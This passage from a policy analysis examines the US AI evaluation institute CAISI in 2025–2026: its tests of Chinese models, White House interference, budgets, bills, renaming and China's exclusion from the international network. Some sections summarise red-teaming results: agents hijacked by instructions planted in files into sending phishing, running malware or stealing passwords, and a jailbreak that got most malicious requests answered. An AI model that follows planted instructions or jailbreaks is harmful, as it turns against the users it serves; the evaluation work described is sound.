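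Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first report came out on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), some public and some private.

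The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini matched DeepSeek's best model at an average cost 35 percent lower.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to bypass a model's safeguards, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious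 requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The most political finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did when asked politically sensitive questions.

### Later evaluations

In December 2025, CAISI (2025) published a shorter evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. When asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, it agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report.

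By the next report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, CAISI had adopted a way of combining results that comes from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

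CAISI (2026) concluded from these scores that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, and so about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Open to the public? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMT 2025 | Advanced school mathematics | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |
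| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Partly | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro nearly matches the American models in mathematics and science but is far behind on the two benchmarks whose tasks are not fully public. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions that are already online, which may explain part of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because V4 Pro also did badly on the public hacking challenges.

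CAISI also reported results that favoured the Chinese model. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall, it performed about as well as an American model six months older, and at hacking about as well as one around four months older. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

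### Criticism of the tests

Eric Hartford, who develops AI models, called CAISI's 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objects that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. He adds that CAISI checked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and that it found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models. Hartford has an interest in the argument because he makes uncensored models and so regards weak safeguards as less of a fault than CAISI does.

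Hartford is right that CAISI tested for only one country's bias. Its Kimi K2 report also scored GPT-5, but again for agreement with Chinese talking points. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because it included gpt-oss, but it left out well-known ones such as Meta's Llama. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek report doesn't mention any backdoors, though Lutnick had told CAISI to look for them.

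Keeping a benchmark private keeps its answers out of training data, but it also means that a sceptic in Beijing has to trust the American government. CAISI took two steps that reduced the room for manipulation in its evaluation of V4 Pro. It fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to show that it was running the model properly. Outsiders still cannot check the PortBench result.

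The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has "its own political agenda". It contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, in which the gap stayed roughly constant. The two can be reconciled by measuring the gap in time. CAISI wrote that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months, and a constant lead in months produces a larger difference in scores when models improve faster.

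Small differences between CAISI's results also deserve caution. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. A joint British and American assessment later that month gave the same model 24 percent, a difference larger than the margin of error in the first report.

### Safety evidence or trade policy

Lutnick used the DeepSeek report as a tool of trade policy. He announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's staff were more careful, and MeriTalk quotes their disclaimer that the report does not assert any model's "superiority over any other model". Few foreign readers will have read the disclaimer. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) ran under the heading "Tech war" and highlighted the phrase "adversary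 AI".

The first report also made this reading natural because it covered cost, download numbers and political narratives, which matter to a government competing for customers but are little help in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The 2026 reports contain less of this. CAISI still compared costs in its V4 Pro report, but neither that report nor the one on GLM-5.2 includes a test of political narratives, and the GLM-5.2 report concentrates on capabilities, hacking and safeguards.

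UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the report closest to shared safety evidence. The two institutes published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the model's weights. They tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but acknowledged that the simulation had no active defenders and that they had run only a few tests.

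A network administrator in Shanghai could use that warning as easily as one in London. Chinese regulators could also use the finding that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions, whatever they think of Lutnick. The reports also contain evidence about the dangers of American models. To measure full ability, CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which suggests that the developers cooperated. Anthropic's Mythos Preview then scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, nearly three times GLM-5.2's score. A Chinese official who trusts these figures has more reason to worry about American models than about Chinese ones.

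That official might not trust the evaluations, however. All five are of Chinese models, with American ones used for comparison, and CAISI conducted four of them alone and the fifth with a close ally. American politicians also use the results. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the V4 Pro evaluation alongside an article about White House curbs on the institute. Both governments would find the results more credible if Chinese and American evaluators tested the same models from both countries and published the findings together. The technical obstacles are smaller than the political ones, because CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already use Inspect, the UK institute's testing software.

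## Downgrading an institute: the United States in 2026

In May 2026 the US institute published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and announced testing agreements with three more American companies. By November it had lost two directors, and White House officials had told it to stop publishing and begun to take charge of its senior staff. Nobody cut its budget or withdrew its mandate, but it lost some control over its own work. These changes are harder for outsiders to measure than a budget cut.

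### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Some officials told the Wall Street Journal that the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with the company, in a June story that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

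If those accounts are right, the dismissal shows that the White House cared more about the quarrel than about keeping a highly respected specialist. It also showed any successor that the White House could end the job within a week. It reveals little about how dangerous the White House thought AI was, because an administration can fear AI and still distrust Anthropic.

Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over later in April. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July and that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. A department official claimed that Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start and that Raman had already spent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job.

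On that account, Fall's exit was a planned handover rather than a second dismissal. But no successor was ready. More than three months later, the institute still had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so the institute has no full-time leader to argue for it in Washington.

### A missing announcement and a halt to reports

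NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allowed CAISI to test models before and after release, and built on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to suit Lutnick and the White House. The announcement disappeared from the website before the end of the month.

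Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed it without explanation. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that White House officials had ordered the removal while they completed an executive order on AI testing. Both accounts can be true. The removal made CAISI's access to models less visible, but there is no sign that it reduced that access, since neither account mentions a company withdrawing from its agreement.

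In the executive order he signed on 2 June, President Trump asked companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect.

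The newspaper's unnamed sources described a struggle over who should test AI models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted evaluations to give more weight to security, now that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. Other officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing by anybody could delay new products. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its power and publicly called for it to get more resources. The company may also have had commercial reasons, because security agencies might be quicker than a civilian office to delay a release.

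The administration may have stopped the reports because it had lost interest in dangerous models, or because it had become more worried about them and wanted the findings kept secret. The sources' account fits the second explanation better, at least for hacking. It is less clear whether Cairncross and Bessent were also worried about losing control of AI, a risk that doesn't mainly involve keeping secrets from attackers.

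The halt was also incomplete. In July, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with the UK institute, a report on Kimi K3. Both are Chinese models, so officials may have made an exception for foreign systems, or meant the instruction to apply only to American ones. No official is known to have explained this. In November, the Associated Press still said the institute had stopped publishing its research.

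### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press. In a related letter to senior officials on 3 August, five Democratic senators objected to what they called the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to restricting access to advanced models, and asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days. They warned that sudden restrictions could drive foreign customers towards Chinese models, and wanted Congress to write the testing process into law.

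The White House completed a voluntary testing framework that month but had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. Outsiders therefore could see neither the rules for testing American models nor the results.

On 19 August the Commerce Department also revised its scientific integrity policy, which covers NIST. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objects that the department removed promises to protect data from suppression, delay or alteration, along with a provision for independent reviews. In a second letter, the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) lists NIST among the agencies whose data the public needs to be able to trust.

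Both letters are mainly about the census and economic statistics. The department made the change a day after the Census Bureau published a disputed report on voting by noncitizens, so the change is poor evidence of the administration's views on AI. It still matters to the institute, because evaluators now have one fewer written rule to cite if a superior tells them to withhold or soften a finding.

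### The work that continued

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators could measure what a model could do. Under the new agreements, CAISI could also test in classified settings and bring in evaluators from other agencies through TRAINS, the interagency taskforce on national security testing.

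The Wall Street Journal reported in June that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and coordinating with other agencies after the halt, and two people familiar with its work told Transformer the same in July. CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, and Transformer described its technical staff as among the best in Washington. In October, Reuters reported that the institute still had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

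CAISI did not publish most of the 40 or more tests it had completed by May, including those of unreleased models. The five published evaluations described in the previous section were all of Chinese models, and two of them came out after May. The public therefore lost less information about American models than the headlines implied, though it did lose the prospect that CAISI might one day report on them.

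The number of evaluations is also a poor guide to their influence. Transformer compared the documents that OpenAI released alongside GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released alongside its Mythos and Fable models. The companies listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately or in classified form, and companies choose what to disclose. But a foreign official reading those documents would see evidence that the British institute had improved American models and no evidence that CAISI had.

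### Money and staff compared with the UK

Published figures for the US institute's budget differ because some include a loan.

| Claim | Source | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million a year | Associated Press | The institute's annual allocation. Congress appropriated up to that amount for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million in 2026 | Transformer | The $10 million appropriation, plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years |
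| About one-eighth of the UK institute's budget | Associated Press | $10 million, which implies a British budget of about $80 million |
| UK funding almost six times as large | Transformer | $15 million, which implies a British budget of just under $90 million |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. Transformer's figure is the better guide to what the institute could spend in 2026, and the Associated Press figure to what Congress had committed to it. A rival judging the government's priorities should rely more on the appropriation, because the loan runs out after two years.

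The two sources roughly agree about the British budget. At $1.33 to the pound, the £66 million that Mint reported would be about $88 million, nearly six times $15 million and nearly nine times $10 million. At the same rate, the extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 equals about 16 years of the American appropriation. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff as the American one, according to Transformer.

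The gap is striking because the United States has a much larger economy and most of the companies whose models both institutes want to test. The American institute's budget suggests that the United States had never made it a high priority, which a rival could have concluded before Burns lost his job. The gap is not evidence of a downgrading in 2026, because the institute was already small and the loan gave it somewhat more to spend that year.

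### Three bills to strengthen the institute

While the White House was restricting the institute, members of both parties in Congress were trying to make it permanent. No law establishes the institute, so a commerce secretary can rename it, reorganise it or give it new tasks by announcement. Three proposals would establish it in law.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk reports that the bill would write CAISI into law, require safeguards against AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, and set up a coalition with allies on AI standards. It would keep China out of such coalitions unless China met certain trade conditions, and would deny NIST's resources to organisations controlled by foreign adversaries. To an observer in Beijing, the bill would strengthen the institute but make it harder to work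 with.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, just over two weeks after the report that CAISI had to stop publishing. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the institute the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It also calls for a study of whether to move the institute out of NIST.

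Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the work the bill would assign, and offered but then withdrew an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. According to Transformer, the figure was low because House rules prevented the committee from exceeding the appropriators' $20 million ceiling. The bill would only authorize the spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

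The most ambitious proposal is a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for the institute, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license the independent organisations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws, a step most Democrats opposed. By July its sponsors had not introduced it and were trying to pass parts of it separately.

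None of the three bills is known to have gone further than the House committee's vote in June. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The committee's unanimous vote is evidence about Congress, which a rival would miss if it treated the United States as a single actor. A president can withhold support from an institute that legislators of both parties want to keep. A law would be one of the strongest signals available to the government under the theory section's ranking, but a committee vote commits nobody. A law could stop a future secretary from quietly closing the institute, but unless it also covered appointments and publication, the White House could probably still dismiss a director or hold back a report.

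### A third name

The institute's current name comes from a campaign that had little to do with the institute. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the campaign to July 2025, when Trump said in a speech that he disliked the word "artificial". In December he suggested "supreme intelligence", and on 19 September 2026 he polled his social media followers on several alternatives. Three days later he told the UN General Assembly that American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would use "super intelligence". The State Department then instructed American diplomats to use the new term.

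The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, an executive order dated 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. It exempts existing regulations, contracts, grants and historical documents. The legal definition of AI stays the same for now, but Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress to consider. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the order.

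Trump did not mention the institute in the order, and NIST is not known to have announced the institute's new name separately. NIST first published its topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), under an earlier title and last changed it on 30 September 2026. Reuters was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. If the institute changed its name because of the order, it did so within those two weeks.

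The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, puts "innovation" before "standards", and the letters "AI" in the abbreviation now stand for "Advancing Innovation". Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The abbreviation changed by only one letter, and the wording may have been chosen for that reason.

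A rival can learn almost nothing from the renaming about whether the US government cares about AI risks, because the order required every federal agency to adopt the new term. The order itself is a little more informative, since Trump justified the term by the technology's promise and "limitless opportunities" and did not mention its dangers in that passage. The Hindustan Times connects the campaign with public hostility to AI in the United States, where 71 percent of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll wanted stricter guardrails. That would make American voters the main audience, although Trump's hope that other countries would adopt the term suggests he also had foreign audiences in mind.

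The new term could still mislead foreign readers. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. A translator who doesn't know about the order could think CAISSI sets standards for such systems and conclude that Washington expects them soon.

### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department or NIST.

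Eight days later The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to Reuters' summary of the story, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the institute's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

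The two reports may describe the same arrangement at different stages, but they differ on whether it was formal. This is important because Congress could examine a formal move of three senior officials to the White House. An informal request leaves the organisation chart unchanged and gives officials two sets of superiors.

One can see this as a promotion. The institute was weak in 2026 because nobody had to listen to it, and some decisions about particular models went ahead with little input from it. Officials who work beside the president's advisers may get a hearing more easily. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The British government acted on similar reasoning when it moved its institute to the Cabinet Office.

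But the British government is moving a whole institute, with its budget, leadership and freedom to publish. The American plan would take three people out of a small office that has no permanent director. The move could give those three more influence and leave the institute with less.

The White House already had considerable influence over the institute. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months before the October report, or around April. In the months that followed, the White House removed one director, had the announcement of the testing agreements taken down, and told the institute to stop publishing. The White House's June national security memorandum named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out CAISI. If closeness to the White House were going to strengthen the institute, some sign of it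 should have appeared by November.

A counterargument is that Cairncross and Kratsios shared responsibility without full control, and that the move would fix the confusion of those months. The White House official's complaint about coordination fits this, but an official defending the takeover of another department's staff would be likely to say the same thing.

Critics worry most about the evaluators' independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Others feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No such case has been reported. But the president has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which gives his aides a reason to dislike alarming results. Evaluators who answer to those aides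 have less protection than they did at NIST.

On balance, the move appears to demote the institute while promoting some of its expertise. The case for calling it a promotion would be much stronger if the White House took any of three steps that would be visible from abroad: appointing a permanent director, asking Congress for a larger budget, or allowing the reports to resume.

### What a rival can learn once the reports stop

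When the reports stop, foreign observers lose one of the better kinds of evidence about a government's sincerity. Before June, each new report also showed that the institute was still testing models. Afterwards, a month without a report could mean either that evaluators were testing in secret or that they had stopped.

The silence can become more informative over time, however, because officials presented the halt as temporary. To use invented numbers, an analyst in June might have thought it equally likely that the halt was temporary and that officials wanted to end regular publication for good. The chance that regular reports would resume by November was 0.70 if the halt was temporary and 0.05 if it was permanent. By November they had not resumed, so the probability that the halt was temporary falls from 0.50 to 0.24. The silence since August deserves the most weight, because the White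 House had by then finished the testing framework, a main part of carrying out the order.

This is evidence about openness, but what it implies about safety is less certain. In the theory section's example of an institute that lost staff and publications, innocent explanations made the loss much weaker evidence. The US government has such an explanation for the halt, since testing continued and the reported motive was national security. The long vacancy at the top is harder to explain, because a government can keep its tests secret and still appoint someone to run them.

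A rival government can also learn from public appropriations and bills, from companies, which name some of their outside testers when they release a model, and from the UK institute, which publishes research on many of the same systems. But these sources mostly show what the US institute has been given or what others have found. They reveal little about what its own evaluators are finding or whether anyone acts on it.

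Most public information about the institute's troubles in 2026 comes from unnamed officials talking to American journalists. Jervis might have called these leaks indices, since the government did not stage them for foreigners, but leakers often have a side in the dispute. A White House official complained about poor coordination, a Commerce official told the story of Lutnick's invitation, and former officials described the informal reporting line. An analyst in Beijing who relies on these accounts will learn a lot about rivalries in Washington but may mistake them for a decision about safety.

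Secrecy also hurts Washington, because it can no longer point to published reports as proof of any serious work its evaluators are doing on catastrophic risks. If the few reports that do appear are all about Chinese models, as the two in July were, Beijing will have more evidence that the institute is a tool of competition and none that it restrains American companies.

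## Admitting or excluding a rival's institute from the international network

The US institute was the first chair of the international network, whose members compare how they test AI models. China has never been a member. The members' choice of whom to admit is evidence of their priorities and also changes what a rival government shows by founding an institute.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The network began at the Seoul AI summit on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union announced their ambition to build a network "among key partners". They might share information about models' abilities and risks and create tests together. China took part in the summit but did not sign the statement. That month the U.S. Department of Commerce named the first partners as the institutes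 of the UK, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and the European AI Office.

Signing in Seoul was neither necessary nor sufficient for a seat. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* points out that Kenya was invited to the first meeting without having signed, while Germany and Italy had signed but were to be represented only through the EU.

The network met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. NIST's fact sheet on the network's launch lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They agreed to work together on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and including more countries and sharing information with them.

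Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images used for fraud or sexual abuse. The US share of $3.8 million was to come through the US Agency for International Development. By June 2025 the Trump administration had largely dismantled that agency, and Singer and colleagues warned of a gap in the network's funding.

### A joint test of AI agents

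The network has published three joint testing exercises. The first was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. All ten members except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

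Singapore's part used 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks. Kenya's institute wrote ten of them, and the rest came from public benchmarks. In some tasks, the request was plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others tested for agent hijacking, where the request was innocent but a file contained an instruction to send somebody money or private data. In a few, the request was only careless, such as posting a batch of messages, one of which included a password. All the tools were simulated, so a mistake could do no real damage.

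The institutes translated the tasks from English into eight other languages, including Mandarin. Singapore then tested two models on them. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators checked those judgements. An agent passed a malicious task only if it refused, and refusing an innocent task counted as a failure. The institutes were more interested in whether the method worked than in the models' scores, so they recorded how often the judging models disagreed with the humans. The judging models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

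Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the members' roles in all three exercises. They found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, though both had translated, annotated and analysed results. They caution that the reports may omit some roles and that Canada may have chosen its part.

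American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could help China build models with dangerous abilities. That worry is reasonable for the cyberattack tests, where a partner might learn methods that attackers could use, but less so for translating fraud tasks into Mandarin or testing a model that is already public. The network could have offered China a limited role without giving Chinese evaluators access to an unreleased American model.

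### Why China was absent

There are three competing explanations of China's absence, and DigiChina concludes that the "back story remains unclear".

The simplest explanation for China's absence is that it had no national institute to send in November 2024. DigiChina thinks this was at least part of the reason. But the lack of an institute cannot have ruled China out by itself, because France was a founding member two months before it announced its own. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identified several government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes. The organisers could have invited one of them, but that would have meant taking sides among groups still competing to become China's institute.

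Another explanation is that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners. The phrase "key partners" in the Seoul statement suggests this, as does the Commerce Department's earlier promise to work with "ally and partner nations". *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2024) described the San Francisco delegates as officials from US allies. TIME reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned in a recorded message against letting China's Communist Party "write the rules of the road". Schumer did not choose the members, but his message shows how politically difficult it would have been to admit China.

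The Biden administration allowed some contact with China. Two months before the meeting, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that every country ought to be able to agree on preventing the use of AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. She was "still trying to figure out exactly who else might come in terms of scientists", according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. The organisers invited scientists from governments outside the network, and individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, so Beijing evidently did not stop them from going. China had no formal seat, and the experts' attendance doesn't show whether that was because it had no institute or because the members did not want it.

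The third explanation is that Beijing feared a public refusal. ChinaTalk argued before the meeting that China would be embarrassed if it copied a Western institution to join a Western-led club and was then "passed over". This fear would explain why months of rumours in 2024 produced no announcement, but the rivalry among Chinese bidders explains the delay equally well. The place and date of CnAISDA's launch give some support to the third explanation. In San Francisco, France's AI minister, Clara Chappaz, said of the coming Paris summit that "everyone will be invited" (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). Less than three months later, China launched CnAISDA in Paris, at an event where it was unlikely to be turned away. However, Paris was simply the next summit, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed the fear.

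These three explanations can all be partly right. If Beijing expected the organisers to prefer allies, it had a reason to wait before founding an institute, and the wait gave the organisers an easy reason to leave China out. The preference for like-minded partners has the best evidence, because it is the only explanation that also covers why China did not become a member after February 2025. China then had an institute and had publicly asked other countries' institutes to work with it.

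The American position is now much plainer. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US institute gives "counter authoritarian influence" as one of its aims in the network. That statement comes from a different administration, so it is poor evidence of the organisers' motives in 2024, but it suggests that China would face open American opposition if it applied now.

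### Founding an institute to gain entry

Founding an institute is weaker evidence of concern about safety when a government must do so to get a seat in the network. In the theory section's invented example, founding an institute without a budget raised the analyst's estimate that the government gave safety high priority from 0.30 to 0.36. If the promise of a seat raised the probability of founding one from 0.90 to 0.95 for high-priority governments and from 0.70 to 0.85 for low-priority ones, her estimate would rise only to 0.32.

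If governments expect to be refused whatever they do, both kinds have less reason to found an institute. The low-priority kind may lose almost all its motive, while the high-priority kind still wants the research. If the probabilities of founding one fell to 0.60 for the high-priority kind and 0.30 for the low-priority kind, the same founding would raise her estimate to 0.46. An institute is therefore better evidence of high priority when its government expects to be refused than when it has already been invited. This result depends on expected refusal discouraging low-priority governments proportionally more. If it halved both of the original probabilities, her estimate would stay at 0.36.

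By February 2025 the network had left China out, but France was welcoming everyone to Paris. DigiChina expected continued opposition but thought CnAISDA might open the way to membership, so an observer could not assume that Beijing had given up on joining.

CnAISDA's activity outside the network is a little more informative about its purpose. Adan and colleagues still counted the same ten members in November 2026, and there is no public record of CnAISDA applying or being invited. CnAISDA is itself organized as a network, but that did not rule out membership in principle, since Canada's and France's institutes have the same design and were already members. It was still holding meetings on frontier AI safety in July 2026, 17 months after its launch, so membership cannot have been its only purpose. But those meetings took little effort and brought in foreign delegations, which a government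 interested mainly in access would also have wanted.

By leaving China out without offering terms, the members also lost a chance to learn more about whether Beijing was sincere. They could have asked for something an insincere government would dislike, such as published tests of its own companies' models, and seen whether it agreed. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposed several levels of membership, including affiliates and observers. The network could use such levels to admit a rival as an observer first and require evidence of real work before giving it a larger role. However, existing members might not meet a strict test themselves. The US institute has published no full evaluation of an American model under its current leadership arrangements, and it would be hard for the network to require such evaluations from China without also requiring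 them from the United States.

### The Entity List and contact with CnAISDA

In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, the United States added one of CnAISDA's eight members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), to the Entity List, an export-control list kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to AI Frontiers, the listing prohibits organisations under US jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it, and officials generally justify such listings by ties to foreign military activity. No public evidence connects this listing with CnAISDA's founding.

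The list does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and AI Frontiers expects a "chilling effect". An American evaluator can presumably still hear a BAAI researcher speak at a conference. Giving that researcher unpublished testing software is riskier, but joint testing depends on such exchanges. Americans could also become cautious about working with the other seven members, because they cannot be sure that material shared with CnAISDA will not reach BAAI.

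Nobody seems to have measured how much contact the listing prevented, but members of American delegations still attended CnAISDA's closed meeting in Shanghai in 2026. Other countries have more freedom. Singapore had already worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and the UK institute had approached Chinese organisations. Singapore would be an obvious place to start if the network wanted to try cooperating with CnAISDA. One of the Senate bills described earlier could make this harder, because it would keep China out of US-led coalitions on AI standards unless China met trade conditions.

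### The network drops "safety"

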